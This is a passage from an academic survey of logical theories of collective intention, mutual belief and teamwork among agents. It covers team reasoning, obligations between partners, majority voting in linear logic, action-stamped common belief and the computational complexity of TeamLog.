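Gold and Sugden call an intention collective if it results from reasoning of this kind. The Hawk-Dove players' intentions are not collective, because each player worked out the best reply to what the other would do. The intentions of the drivers at the junction are presumably not collective either, if each driver is only adjusting to the other car.

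The game Hi-Lo provides one reason to take team reasoning seriously. Two players each choose "high" or "low". They get 2 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and nothing if their choices differ. High seems obviously right, and in an experiment that Gold and Sugden report, 54 of 56 students chose it. Yet standard game theory cannot derive this choice from the players' rationality. A rational player should match whatever the other player will choose, and the theory gives no reason to expect high rather than low. A team reasoner can derive the choice, because the best combination for "us" is for both to choose high.

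The same choices can come from individual reasoning. If each player thinks the other is equally likely to choose either option, high is worth 1 on average and low is worth 0.5, so both choose high. Gold and Sugden say that these players have no collective intention. They have none under CI_G either, because neither believes that the other intends to choose high. But suppose the players come from a place where everybody has always chosen high. Each may then expect the other to choose high and want the other to intend it, so they have a collective intention under CI_G. Gold and Sugden would still ask whether each player had considered what "we" should do or had only predicted the other's choice.

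Team reasoners can work out the best combination of actions for a new problem, while agents that rely on a custom have nothing to go on. A designer can also decide which kind of reasoning to build into a program. However, team reasoning does not determine what to do if two combinations are equally good, and it does not explain why people identify with one group rather than another. It also requires common knowledge, which is hard to produce by sending messages. Sugden has developed a version that requires only that members have reason to believe certain things about one another. Gold and Sugden compare endorsing this form of reasoning to ratifying a treaty that comes into force only once enough other countries have ratified it.

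### What partners owe each other

Margaret Gilbert objects that all these accounts leave out obligation. In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, she sets out criteria that an account built from personal intentions has trouble meeting, including that people who share an intention are obliged to one another to act on it. If two people are on a walk together and one turns back without a word, the other has grounds for complaint. Personal intentions create no such obligation, because people can change their own plans as they please. Adding more personal intentions, or beliefs about them, doesn't create one either. Gilbert's alternative is a joint commitment, which neither person can cancel alone. Gold and Sugden explain that this is a conceptual claim, not a moral one. People form a "plural subject" by exchanging commitments, and making a commitment means putting oneself under an obligation.

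The joint persistent goal does not meet this demand. Under its definition, a member who learns that the goal is impossible has a goal of telling the others, but no obligation to them. If driver a simply deserts, driver b cannot complain that a broke their commitment, because the definition implies that they never had one. CI_G contains no obligations either.

Bratman replies that such obligations usually accompany a shared intention but are not part of it. People who make plans together generally encourage each other to rely on them, and it is wrong to let someone down after doing so. This explains the walker's complaint without any special kind of commitment. It also allows for exceptions, since two singers might each announce that they may stop at any moment and still sing a duet. Gilbert can answer that the obligations do not come from ordinary morality, because partners in a crime also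 seem to owe each other something.

The singers are clearly collaborating while they sing, which is a good reason not to make obligation a condition of collaboration. But a designer whose agents need to hold one another to account will have to represent obligations separately.

### From intending to acting

Groups can have all the right attitudes, and even obligations, without ever doing anything. Wooldridge and Jennings divide cooperative problem solving into four stages:

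1. **Recognition.** An agent with a goal sees that a group could achieve it, and either cannot achieve it alone or would rather not.
2. **Team formation.** The agent seeks help. If it succeeds, the group is jointly committed to the goal but does not yet have a plan.
3. **Plan formation.** The members negotiate a plan.
4. **Team action.** They carry it out.

A collective intention exists by the end of the second stage. By Saget and Guyomard's criterion, two mathematicians who collectively intend to prove a theorem are therefore already collaborating, even if they never start work on it. None of the definitions requires them to start. No axiom connects the intentions in CI_G with actions. Agents can have a joint persistent goal forever, because the Until clause is also true if they keep wanting the goal and never learn what has become of it. A collective commitment adds a plan and promises,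 but the promises consist of what the members intend, want and believe.

Saget and Guyomard could reply that talking about a proof is an activity too. They adopt Herbert Clark's distinction between the activity that a conversation serves, such as making dinner, and managing the conversation. The mathematicians might be collaborating on their discussion, though not on a proof. But then each activity needs its own collective intention, and the criterion has to specify which activity the agents are collaborating on.

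Ludwig's analysis of sentences such as "We sang the national anthem" suggests how to add the missing action. The sentence can mean that each person sang it, perhaps on different days, or that they sang it together. Writing G for the group and e for an event, one can express the two meanings in simplified form as follows:

- Separately: ∀x∈G ∃e (Singing(e) ∧ Agent(x, e))
- Together: ∃e (Singing(e) ∧ ∀x∈G Agent(x, e) ∧ nobody outside G is an agent of e)

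Apart from the condition about outsiders, the two formulas differ only in the order of "for every member" and "there is an event". In the second formula, there is one event in which every member takes part. All the agents are individuals, so no group agent is necessary.

The second formula alone is not enough for collaboration, because people can bring about a single event together by accident, as when several households block the same drain. For the singers to have sung together intentionally, each must also have intended this event as something they would all do. A better criterion would therefore be that a group collaborates on an action when its members are doing it together because they collectively intend to. By this criterion, the mathematicians start collaborating on the proof when they start working on it.

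### When the group and its members disagree

Under all the definitions so far, a group collectively intends φ only if every member intends φ. Committees and courts often act without such unanimity. Butterfill (2025) distinguishes three philosophical explanations of shared intention, which appeal to a plural subject, an aggregate subject or only individuals, and argues that each is the only correct explanation for some cases. Majority voting may produce an attitude that belongs to a group but not to all its members.

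Porello (2017), in *Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes*, starts from the United States Supreme Court case *Arizona v. Fulminante*, in which the Court had to decide whether a defendant should get a new trial. Let p be "the confession was coerced", q "the confession affected the outcome" and r "there must be a new trial". All the judges accepted the legal rule p ∧ q → r. Porello illustrates the problem with the votes of three of the nine judges.

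| | p | q | p ∧ q | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no | no |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each of p, q and the rule, and a majority rejects r. The defendant gets a new trial if the court votes on p and q and then applies the rule, but not if it votes directly on r.

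Many theorists respond by replacing majority voting with some other procedure. Porello keeps it and changes the logic in which the group reasons, using a form of linear logic. This logic gives up two principles of classical logic, φ → (ψ → φ) and (φ → (φ → ψ)) → (φ → ψ). Without them, "and" splits into two connectives, which have the following meanings for a voting group:

- p & q: a single majority accepts both p and q.
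- p ⊗ q: one majority accepts p, and a majority that may be different accepts q.

In the example, the court accepts p ⊗ q but not p & q, because only judge 1 accepts both propositions. Translating every "and" in the judges' votes as & removes the contradiction, because p & q no longer follows from p and q.

Porello proves that this always works, provided the number of voters is odd and each gives a consistent set of answers to all the questions. In the part of the logic that contains only & and its related connectives, every contradiction comes down to a conflict between at most two formulas. If two conflicting formulas each won a majority, at least one voter must have accepted both, because any two majorities of the same group share a member. That voter's answers would then be inconsistent, contrary to the assumption.

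Whether the defendant gets a new trial depends on the form of the rule, which the logic leaves open. The defendant gets one if the rule is "if p ⊗ q, then r", but not if it is "if p & q, then r", because no single majority accepts both conditions. The court has to choose, since adopting both versions brings the contradiction back. Porello treats the ⊗ version as a constraint on how the group reasons after the vote, separate from the questions its members answer for themselves.

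Porello also labels each attitude with the members who support it. The court's beliefs include B_{1,2} p and B_{1,3} q. From these one can infer a belief in p ⊗ q, but not in p & q. The label on the belief in p ⊗ q combines the two majorities and counts judge 1 twice. One could drop the labels and treat the court as a single agent that believes whatever some majority believes. This agent must not combine its beliefs with &, or it would believe both p & q and its negation. It would therefore reason more strangely than any KD45 agent, which always believes the conjunction of its beliefs.

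Group attitudes of this kind do not require collaboration. Porello points out that they do not presuppose a shared goal and gives the example of three smoke sensors in a room. If the alarm goes off when two of them detect smoke, the sensors have a group "belief" about the smoke but no collective intention.

The judges, by contrast, do collaborate, although they cannot collectively intend to refuse the new trial, because judge 1 is against refusing it. They can collectively intend to settle the case by voting and to carry out the result. Judge 1 then helps to carry out the decision despite having voted against it. This collective intention is the same whether or not the defendant gets a new trial, so to predict what the court will do, one also has to know how the judges voted, what they voted on and which version of the rule they apply.

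## Whether collaboration requires mutual belief

Joint persistent goals, CI_G and SharedPlans all include mutual belief. The usual argument for requiring it starts from what people must believe before they will act together. Let χ be the proposition that every member does their part of the plan when they should.

1. Each member acts only if they believe χ.
2. All the members take this for granted about one another.
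3. Therefore, when the members act, they mutually believe χ.

Suppose driver a does its part by leading driver b home. By the first premise, a believes χ and so expects b to follow. Since a assumes that b follows only if b believes χ, a concludes that b believes χ. Driver a can work out that b reasons the same way about a, and so on to every level. In the logic, the premises amount to χ → E_G χ being true at every world, and the induction rule then gives χ → C_G χ.

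In *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, Meir Friedenberg and Joseph Halpern trace this reasoning to Cohen and Levesque, Bratman, Tuomela, Grosz and Kraus, and others, and find a gap in it. E_G χ means that everyone believes χ at the same moment, but under the first premise each member need only believe χ when that member acts. If everyone has to act at once, as in the coordinated attack, the two conditions are equivalent and mutual belief is necessary. If members act at different times, the conclusion does not follow. *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (2026) still makes the general claim, describing common knowledge as necessary for coordination.

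### The generals and the traps

Friedenberg and Halpern's counterexample also involves two generals. General Y is on a hill above an enemy that her troops cannot defeat alone. She knows that General Z will reach the hill at noon the next day, but she has to move on before then. Z knows nothing about the enemy. As her training recommends, Y sets traps to delay the enemy's retreat and leaves a soldier behind to tell Z about them. At 11:30 the next morning, she receives a false report of Z's capture and concludes that the enemy will escape. Z arrives at noon and attacks, and the enemy retreats into the traps and is defeated.

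The generals defeated the enemy together, but they never mutually believed that they would. Before noon, Z did not know that the enemy was there, and from 11:30 on, Y thought that Z would never come. But each general had the right beliefs when acting. When Y set the traps, she believed that Z would attack and that, when he did, he would believe that she had set them. When Z attacked, he believed that Y had set the traps and that she had expected him to attack.

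To define this formally, Friedenberg and Halpern use models made up of runs, which are complete histories. A point (r, n) is moment n of run r, and belief arrows connect points. A function t assigns each agent i a time t(i, r) in each run. Time-stamped general belief is then:

M, (r, n) ⊨ E_G^t φ if and only if M, (r, t(i, r)) ⊨ B_i φ for every i in G.

Time-stamped mutual belief, C_G^t φ, requires E_G^t φ, E_G^t E_G^t φ and all further levels. Since n does not appear on the right-hand side of the definition, each of these formulas is true either throughout a run or nowhere in it. In the story, t(Y, r) is the time when Y sets the traps and t(Z, r) is the time when Z arrives. The generals have time-stamped mutual belief in χ if they also believe, in the same time-stamped way, that both will follow their training.

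In a second version of the story, the enemy is in a town with a river to the east. Y sets traps to the south, moves inland to set more to the west, and then sends a soldier north to wait for Z. She again loses hope before Z arrives and attacks. In this version, no single time works as t(Y, r). If it is the moment when Y sets the southern traps, the definition doesn't take into account what she believes while setting the western ones, and she might have lost hope in between.

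Action-stamped mutual belief covers every moment at which a member acts. Let ACTING_{i,G} be true at a point if member i is doing something towards group G's plan at that point.

M, (r, n) ⊨ E_G^a φ if and only if M, (r, n′) ⊨ B_i φ for every i in G and every moment n′ of r at which ACTING_{i,G} is true.

C_G^a φ again requires all the levels. Time-stamped mutual belief is the special case in which each agent acts exactly once, at its assigned time. In a run where nobody acts, E_G^a φ is true for every φ because there are no moments to check. The agents in such a run therefore have action-stamped mutual belief in everything, including contradictions, so the operator lacks axiom D.

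### Changing teams and a late robot

Firefighters start work before they know who else will come, and some leave before others arrive. Friedenberg and Halpern describe such a team by replacing the fixed group G with a function S that gives the members at each point. The formula E_S^a φ requires each agent to believe φ whenever it is a member and acting. The first firefighters need beliefs only about whoever will be in the team, not about particular latecomers.

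The main practical example is a rescue after an earthquake. A collapsed building is stable enough to enter, but people trying to leave might disturb it. The incident commander can wait a week for a machine that lifts the whole roof, or send rescuers in to reinforce parts of the structure so that a smaller robot can take the roof off piece by piece. The reinforcement makes leaving even more dangerous until the robot has finished. The commander chooses the second plan and tells the rescuers to expect the robot in two to three hours. Other buildings also need the robot, and it takes almost eight hours to arrive.

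When the robot arrives, it receives the plan and learns that the rescuers have done their part, but it can't rule out that they have since given up on it. If its program requires mutual belief for joint action, it will therefore refuse to start, and everyone inside will have to wait a week. It can go ahead if its program instead requires action-stamped mutual belief, because the rescuers had the right beliefs when they reinforced the roof.

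This conclusion depends on what counts as acting. Since leaving early is dangerous, staying inside until the robot has finished is arguably part of the rescuers' job. They would then still be acting when the robot arrives, and their possible loss of hope would also rule out action-stamped mutual belief. A designer has to settle such questions when defining ACTING, and also decide whether the robot should radio the rescuers. The example is hypothetical, but it shows how a condition meant to protect teamwork could prevent it.

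### When action-stamped mutual belief is necessary

Friedenberg and Halpern also argue that action-stamped mutual belief is, "in a sense", both necessary and sufficient for joint behaviour. They do not define joint behaviour, but they propose a property that it should have. Let SHOULD_ACT_{i,S} be true when i is supposed to act towards the plan. The formula χ_S is true in a run if every member acts whenever it should. The property, JB_S, is:

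For every point (r, n) and every agent i in S(r, n), M, (r, n) ⊨ ACTING_{i,S} → B_i χ_S.

In words, members act only while believing that everyone will do their part. Jasper and Horace, two incompetent bank robbers, do not meet this condition. They independently decide to rob the same bank on the same day. Each knows about only half of the security systems and disables those. Between them they happen to disable everything, and both escape with a small fortune, unaware of each other. Their behaviour is not joint, because neither believes that anyone else will do anything.

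The theorem states that JB_S holds in a model exactly when C_S^a χ_S is true at every point of it. Friedenberg and Halpern prove it by following chains of belief arrows, but there is a shorter proof:

1. Suppose JB_S holds. Then at every point of every run, a member who acts believes χ_S. This is what E_S^a χ_S means, so E_S^a χ_S is true at every point.
2. Agents believe whatever is true at every point, since their belief arrows lead only to points. So every member who acts also believes E_S^a χ_S, which makes E_S^a E_S^a χ_S true at every point. Repeating this step gives all the levels, and therefore C_S^a χ_S.
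3. Conversely, if C_S^a χ_S is true at every point, so is its first level, E_S^a χ_S. Members who act therefore believe χ_S, which is JB_S.

The proof does not depend on the content of χ_S. Friedenberg and Halpern note that any formula could take its place. If members always believe φ when they act, then they have action-stamped mutual belief in φ, even if φ is unrelated to what they are doing. Similarly, for ordinary belief, a formula that everyone believes at every world is mutually believed at every world. The theorem therefore shows little about acting together in particular. The infinitely many levels of belief come from requiring JB_S at every point of the model, including points that the agents merely consider possible.

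If the property holds only in the actual run, the conclusion can fail. Suppose Y thinks Z is reckless and would attack even if he believed there were no traps.

| Run | What happens | Y's belief arrows when she should set the traps | Z's belief arrows when he should attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| r0 (actual) | Y sets the traps, Z attacks | r1 | r0 |
| r1 | Y sets the traps, Z attacks | r1 | r2 |
| r2 | Y sets no traps, Z attacks | r2 | r2 |

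In r0, both generals act and both believe χ, because both do their parts in r0 and r1. But in r1, the only run that Y considers possible, Z attacks while believing that there are no traps. So Y does not believe that Z will believe χ, and the generals lack action-stamped mutual belief. Yet they rely on each other and win. Ruling this case out requires assuming that the generals take each other's caution for granted, which is the second premise of the original argument. The claim that mutual belief is necessary, in either form, is only as plausible as that premise.

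The claim of sufficiency is also limited because JB_S concerns only beliefs. Friedenberg and Halpern accept that collaboration may require intentions too, and suggest that JB_S could serve as the highest degree of awareness in Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge's collective commitments. But replacing C_G with JB_S would not be enough to make the generals a team in TeamLog, because they have no mutual intention at any moment either. Before noon, Z cannot intend to defeat an enemy he has never heard of, and after 11:30 Y has presumably given up. A designer would also have to tie the intentions to the moments of action.

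### Common knowledge without simultaneity

*Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023), a closely related proposal from economics, starts from the fact that everyone must acquire ordinary common knowledge at the same instant. Halpern and Moses showed that uncertain delivery times can therefore prevent it even when every message arrives. Slight, unpredictable delays in a video meeting can likewise prevent anything people say from becoming common knowledge.

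They therefore attach each agent's knowledge to an event that the agent can recognise, such as sending or receiving a message. A fact is common knowledge between the sender at sending and the recipient at receipt if both events happen and each agent, at its own event, knows the fact, knows that the other knows it at the other's event, and so on. They show that sending a message produces this state exactly when, in every possible history, either both events happen or neither does. Delivery has to be certain, but its timing does not matter, so a note carried by a pigeon that takes seven or eight hours would do if pigeons always arrived.

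Generals can sometimes coordinate an attack even if they lack ordinary common knowledge when they start preparing. Suppose two generals want to attack at sundown if conditions are good, and each needs an hour to prepare. Around noon, one learns that conditions will be good and sends an emissary, who always arrives but may take between one and two hours. The generals have no accurate clocks, so the news becomes ordinary common knowledge only at sundown, too late to prepare. They can still coordinate if the first general starts preparing when the emissary leaves and the second starts when the emissary arrives.

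Gonczarowski and Moses require each agent's event to happen, whereas action-stamped mutual belief concerns only what agents believe if and when they act. As a result, action-stamped mutual belief can exist even when messages may get lost. It can also be mistaken. If the report of Z's capture had been true, Y would have set the traps with the same beliefs, and nobody would have attacked. Which version is better depends on how much harm such a mistake would do. Unused traps do little harm, but an army that attacks alone may be destroyed.

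Friedenberg and Halpern write that nobody seems to have studied action-stamped common belief, but closely related concepts exist. *Timely Coordination in a Multi-Agent System* (2012) restates two of Halpern and Moses's weaker forms of common knowledge, one for agents who each act eventually and one for agents who act at about the same time. *Timely Common Knowledge* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2013) generalises these to actions with other timing constraints. Its definition solves for several linked propositions at once, much as one-sided mutual belief links MB_{i,j} and MB_{j,i}.

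### Being wrong about a partner's intentions

Some philosophers reject the requirement even for people who act at the same time. Blomberg (2016), in *Common Knowledge and Reductionism about Shared Agency*, objects that most accounts that explain joint action by individual attitudes simply assume common knowledge of the participants' intentions. Blomberg argues that, without this common knowledge, people can still be jointly responsible for an action and treat each other as partners rather than as tools. Blomberg considers three arguments that might support the condition and finds one intuitively compelling, but it relies on premises that these accounts cannot use.

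The objection includes a counterexample in which an agent wrongly thinks that the others do not share its intention but still expects them to do what is needed. In a convoy, for instance, driver a might want to get home and think that b is following only to try out a new car, when b also wants to get home. Both drivers have the same goal and do their parts. But a does not believe that b intends to get home, so they have neither a joint persistent goal nor a collective intention in the sense of CI_G.

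Friedenberg and Halpern find Blomberg's counterexample convincing and consistent with their theorem, since χ_S is about what the members will do, not what they intend. This reply defends their account but not the definitions that require mutual belief about intentions. A defender of those definitions could say that beliefs about intentions matter when plans change. For example, if the road is closed, driver a needs to know whether b wants a way home or just a pleasant drive.

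Schönherr (2018) goes further, arguing in *Lucky joint action* that common knowledge of intentions would sometimes prevent a joint action. In one example, two people travel together from Baltimore to Philadelphia. One intends that they go on to New York, the other that they go on to Ocean City, and each wrongly thinks that the other shares their destination. They discover the mismatch in Philadelphia. Had they known about it before leaving, they would have flown separately to their own destinations.

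The travellers may nevertheless satisfy CI_G for the goal of getting to Philadelphia. Each intends to get there, wants the other to intend it too, and correctly believes that the other does. Their mistake concerns a further goal, and CI_G does not require mutual belief about every further goal. The example does count against a stricter rule requiring partners to know all of each other's relevant plans.

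Schönherr also describes a case in which a mistaken belief hinders collaboration. Two people both intend to build a house of cards together, and both know this. But one wrongly thinks the other expects a game of blackjack, and so does not expect help with the house. Beliefs about beliefs matter here because they change what one person expects the other to do.

### Acting together in doubt

Ludwig rejects the first premise of the standard argument, using the example of two criminals who agree that neither will confess if the police catch them. Under interrogation, each learns that confessing would bring immunity if the other stays silent, and each comes to believe that the other will most likely confess. Both keep to the agreement anyway, hoping that the other will too. Ludwig holds that they intentionally frustrate the investigation together, although neither believes that the other is doing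 their part.

Friedenberg and Halpern reply that this is a broader kind of cooperation than the one they analyse. That is fair, but then their result cannot settle whether collaboration in general requires mutual belief. It applies to agents that act only when they are sure of one another. Designers have reason to build such agents when acting alone would be disastrous, as it would be for a general attacking a stronger enemy. An agent that loses little by trying could reasonably act while only hoping that the others will too.

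Philosophers rely heavily on their own judgments about such cases, but *Intuitions about Joint Action* collected judgments from a large sample of people and concluded that intuitions alone may be a poor basis for theories of joint action. A definition written for programs can also be judged by whether the programs succeed.

### One member who knows enough

If members can collaborate without mutual belief, someone may still need to know what is happening. Roy and Schwenkenbecher (2019), in *Shared intentions, loose groups, and pooled knowledge*, study groups that have no formal organisation and no reliable, fully open communication. In their example, Ann and Bob paint a house, supervised by Claire, who is also a member of the team. Claire tells each painter separately that they are part of a team, that she has told the others so, and that she will coordinate the work. Ann and Bob never communicate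 directly, but Claire collects their reports and gives them instructions until they finish.

Common knowledge fails here because Claire has not told Ann that she told Bob that she told Ann. Ann may fill this gap by assuming that everyone got the same message, but Roy and Schwenkenbecher argue that her uncertainty grows with each level. They propose to replace common knowledge with pooled knowledge. A proposition P is pooled knowledge in a group if:

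1. at least one member knows P; and
2. P follows from what the members know between them, and still would if no single member knew P.

The second condition requires the evidence to be spread through the group. Ann, Bob and Claire each know their own intentions, and together this knowledge implies what the whole team intends. Claire also knows what the whole team intends, which makes her a "witness". Roy and Schwenkenbecher take Bratman's conditions on intentions and require that these be pooled knowledge and that the witnesses be aware of their special position. Claire intends that the team paint the house by means of everyone's compatible plans, and she sees that only she can make the plans fit together, so she has reason to coordinate them.

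They contrast this with theories that have no such condition, including Ludwig's. Suppose many people who cannot organise each cut their carbon emissions, hoping to close a gap in climate policy, and enough of them happen to do so. On Ludwig's theory, they can share an intention just as people with coordinators can. But the unorganised people cannot adjust the plan or bargain over it, and it would be hard to blame them as a group if it failed. Pooled knowledge explains the difference, because only the organised group has witnesses.

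The painters example is a better argument against requiring common knowledge than against requiring mutual belief. Ann and Bob can have mutual belief without any further messages if they both assume that Claire tells everyone the same things, and assume that the others assume it. Claire and each painter, as a pair, also still have common knowledge of her role as coordinator. Roy and Schwenkenbecher say that weaker forms of openness may be enough elsewhere. Claire's position resembles that of the mastermind who ran the spies, except that the painters know and share the goal.

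### Groups seen from outside

Two other theories define what a group does or intends without referring to what its members believe about one another. Singh (1990), in *Group Intentions*, objected that the mutual belief required by the early theories of Grosz and Sidner and of Cohen and Levesque takes too much communication and computation, and ignores a group's internal structure. For example, a builder who puts up the walls may not care about the roof, even though the building team intends to put one on. Singh also objected that, for a group of one, these theories replace a plain intention with an endless series of beliefs about it. This objection is weak against TeamLog, because its agents are aware of their own intentions anyway.

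In Singh's theory, a group consists of its members and the rules for their interaction, and its strategy consists of the members' strategies. The group intends p if it has a strategy that brings about p whenever the members carry it out successfully. Singh applies this to a game in which four blue agents chase a red one across a grid and win by occupying the four squares next to it. Each blue agent intends only to reach its own side of the red agent. The group intends to win, even if its members don't know they belong to a group.

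Singh treats awareness as an optional addition. A blue agent that knows the group's aim could leave its own square to stop the red agent from escaping, so groups with this awareness are more robust. In the strongest version, the members mutually believe that each has its strategy, and they also have mutual beliefs about what each strategy is for. This version comes close to Grosz and Sidner's theory.

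Troquard (2025), in *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, defines group action by who helps whom. Let E_i φ mean that i brings about φ, and A_j φ that j tries to. Then i successfully assists j in achieving φ if:

[i : j]φ = E_i(A_j φ → φ) ∧ A_j φ

In words, j tries to achieve φ, and i makes sure that φ is true if j tries. The same definition applies to subgroups. A group brings about φ if its subgroups assist one another in a suitable pattern that includes every member. When three people lift a piano, for example, each assists the other two. The designer decides which patterns are suitable. The group needs a goal, but its members do not have to be collectively aware of it.

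Both theories can describe ant colonies or large companies, where mutual belief is impossible. But neither distinguishes the bank robbers from a team. If Jasper and Horace count as a group with no rules of interaction, then by Singh's basic definition the group intends to disable the whole security system, because their combined strategies disable it. They also seem to satisfy Troquard's formula, since each tries to disable the security and each makes the other's attempt succeed. Troquard informally describes helping as action intended to benefit someone else, which would exclude the robbers, but the formula omits that intention.

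## How hard it is to compute with these definitions

A designer who describes what the members of a team should believe and intend may want to check that the description is consistent. Suppose two mathematicians are to work as a team, so the description includes CI_{1,2} φ, but agent 1 is to begin by doubting agent 2's interest, so it also includes B_1 ¬I_2 φ. No model makes both formulas true. Collective intention includes mutual belief in the mutual intention, so agent 1 would have to believe both that agent 2 intends φ and that agent 2 does not. If the designer asks only for MI_{1,2} φ, the conflict disappears, since a team can have a mutual intention without its members realising it.

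The satisfiability problem is to decide whether a formula is true at some world of some model. In model checking, the model and the world are given, and the computer only has to check the formula there by following the model's arrows. Dziubiński, Verbrugge and Dunin-Kȩplicz (2006), in *Complexity issues in multiagent logics*, note that model checking is easier and that existing methods do it in reasonable time if the model is not too large. But a designer who has only a specification has no model to check. Dziubiński (2010), in *Complexity issues in multimodal logics for multiagent systems*, adds that agents may need satisfiability tests while they run. If an agent reasons in the logic, ψ follows from its information exactly when that information and ¬ψ are not satisfiable together.

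### What the full logic costs

Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory needed in the worst case grows with the length of the input. Three classes matter here:

- NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXPTIME contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time.

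A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Each class in the list contains the one before it. A PSPACE-complete problem is easier than an EXPTIME-complete one only if the two classes differ, as is usually assumed.

Dziubiński and his co-authors proved that satisfiability is PSPACE-complete for the part of TeamLog that has only individual beliefs, goals and intentions. With two or more agents, it is already PSPACE-complete for beliefs alone. Adding goals and intentions could have made the problem harder, because combining two fairly simple logics can produce one whose satisfiability problem is undecidable.

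The algorithm tries to build a tree of worlds. If the formula contains ¬B_1 p, for example, the tree needs a world that agent 1 considers possible and where p is false. Each step to a new world normally uses up one layer of operators. Belief steps are the exception because they leave the agent's attitudes unchanged. For the same reason, the algorithm never needs to take two belief steps in a row for the same agent. For a formula of length m, no branch is longer than about m² steps. The algorithm can therefore explore one branch at a time and reuse the memory for the next.

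The satisfiability problem becomes EXPTIME-complete when the logic includes mutual belief, mutual intention and collective intention. It stays EXPTIME-complete when propositional dynamic logic, which describes what is true after a sequence of actions, is added. The algorithm for the full logic starts with every way of making the relevant subformulas true or false, and treats each as a possible world. It then repeatedly deletes worlds that lack something their formulas require. For example, a world where ¬B_1 p is true requires an accessible world where p is false. If a world where the original formula is true survives, the remaining worlds form a model of the formula. The number of worlds at the start is exponential in the length of the formula, and each round deletes at least one, so the number of rounds is at most exponential.

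### A short formula and a long chain

The branches no longer have to be short, because a formula can use C_G to impose a rule on every world the group can reach. Dziubiński and colleagues use this to build a binary counter. A version with three bits needs three propositions, q₁, q₂ and q₃, which stand for the digits of a number from right to left. All three are false at the first world, so the number there is 000. Let ρ be the conjunction of these rules:

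- If q₁ is false, agent 1 believes that q₁ is true and that the other digits are as they are here.
- If q₁ is true and q₂ is false, agent 2 believes that q₁ is false, q₂ is true, and q₃ is as it is here.
- If q₁ and q₂ are true and q₃ is false, agent 2 believes that q₁ and q₂ are false and q₃ is true.

"As it is here" is easy to express. For q₃ and agent 1, it is (q₃ → B_1 q₃) ∧ (¬q₃ → B_1 ¬q₃). The whole formula is then:

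¬q₁ ∧ ¬q₂ ∧ ¬q₃ ∧ ρ ∧ C_{1,2} ρ

Both agents have consistent beliefs, so every world has at least one outgoing belief arrow for each agent. Agent 1's arrow from 000 must lead to a world numbered 001. From there, agent 2's arrow must lead to 010, agent 1's next arrow to 011, and so on up to 111. The formula therefore cannot be true in a model with fewer than eight worlds.

A counter with n bits has n rules, each with at most about n parts, so the formula's length grows roughly as n². The chain has 2ⁿ worlds.

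| Bits | Rules | Worlds in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 30 | 1,073,741,824 |

Without C_{1,2}, the designer would have to write the rules out again for every step of the chain.

A long chain shows that storing one branch at a time won't work, but not that every method needs exponential time. To prove the latter, Dziubiński and colleagues use a game in which two players take turns placing coloured tiles in a corridor. Adjacent sides must match, and the first player wins if a special tile ends up in the first column. Deciding whether the first player can force a win is known to be EXPTIME-hard. They encode the game in a formula, using worlds for positions, agent 1's arrows for the first player's moves, agent 2's arrows for the second player's, and the counter for the round number. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the first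 player has a winning strategy, so a fast test for satisfiability would also solve the game quickly.

Mutual intention is as hard to compute with as mutual belief, even when there is only one agent. Mutual belief is that hard only with at least two agents, because one agent's mutual belief with itself is ordinary belief.

### Limiting depth and vocabulary

One remedy is to limit how deeply operators may be nested. A plain proposition has depth 0, B_1 p has depth 1, and B_1 I_2 p has depth 2. For individual attitudes, any fixed limit makes satisfiability NP-complete. For the full logic, satisfiability is still EXPTIME-complete with a limit of 2, because the formula for the tiling game has only that depth. A stricter limit would exclude collective intention itself, because its definition has MI_G inside C_G.

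Limiting the number of propositions does not by itself reduce the complexity either. Even with a single proposition p, the individual part remains PSPACE-complete and the full logic EXPTIME-hard, because nested formulas about p can replace the missing propositions.

Limiting both makes satisfiability solvable in linear time. Only finitely many formulas then differ in meaning, so a program can keep a fixed list of models and test each new formula in all of them. But the list is long, and Dziubiński notes that the constant factor in the running time grows exponentially with the number of propositions. Twenty propositions have more than a million combinations of truth values, even without modal operators.

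### Restricting what goes inside what

*Modal context restriction for multiagent BDI logics* (Dziubiński, 2021) instead limits which modal operators may appear directly inside others, with no modal operator in between. In C_G(p ∧ I_1 q), for instance, I_1 is directly inside C_G. The restriction has three versions.

| Restriction | What it forbids |
|---|---|
| R1 | Directly inside C_G, for groups of two or more: beliefs of G's members, and mutual beliefs of groups that overlap with G. Directly inside MI_G: intentions of members, and mutual intentions of overlapping groups, even if beliefs of the member concerned come in between |
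| R2 | Everything R1 forbids. Also, directly inside C_G: goals and intentions of members, and mutual intentions of overlapping groups |
| R1(c) | Everything R1 forbids. Also, more than c different formulas about such goals and intentions directly inside any one C_G |

The belief counter breaks all three, because it has B_1 and B_2 directly inside C_{1,2}. The restrictions reduce the complexity as follows.

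| Language | Any depth | Depth limited to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Individual attitudes only | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| Full TeamLog | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete, even at depth 2 |
| TeamLog with R1 | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete, even at depth 2 |
| TeamLog with R2 | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| TeamLog with R1(c), for a fixed c | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |

R1 leaves more computation than R2 because it still allows a counter made of intentions. Each world has two numbers, one recorded in agent 1's intentions and the other in agent 2's. Agents are aware of their own intentions, so agent 1's belief arrows cannot change the first number and agent 2's cannot change the second. The formula requires the group to mutually believe that the second number equals the first or is one higher. The numbers can then rise only one step at a time, so it again takes an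 exponentially long chain to reach the highest number.

Dziubiński's algorithm for R1 checks such chains without storing them. To check whether a chain of up to 1,024 steps connects two worlds, it tries each possible midpoint and looks for a chain of up to 512 steps on either side. It keeps halving the chains in this way, reusing the memory each time, until it reaches single steps after ten rounds. This takes a lot of time but only a polynomial amount of memory.

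R2 is too strict for teamwork because it forbids C_G MI_G φ, and therefore collective intention. R1 allows collective intention, and so does R1(1), because C_G has only one formula about intentions directly inside it. A social commitment has two, agent i's intention and agent j's goal, so it satisfies R1(2).

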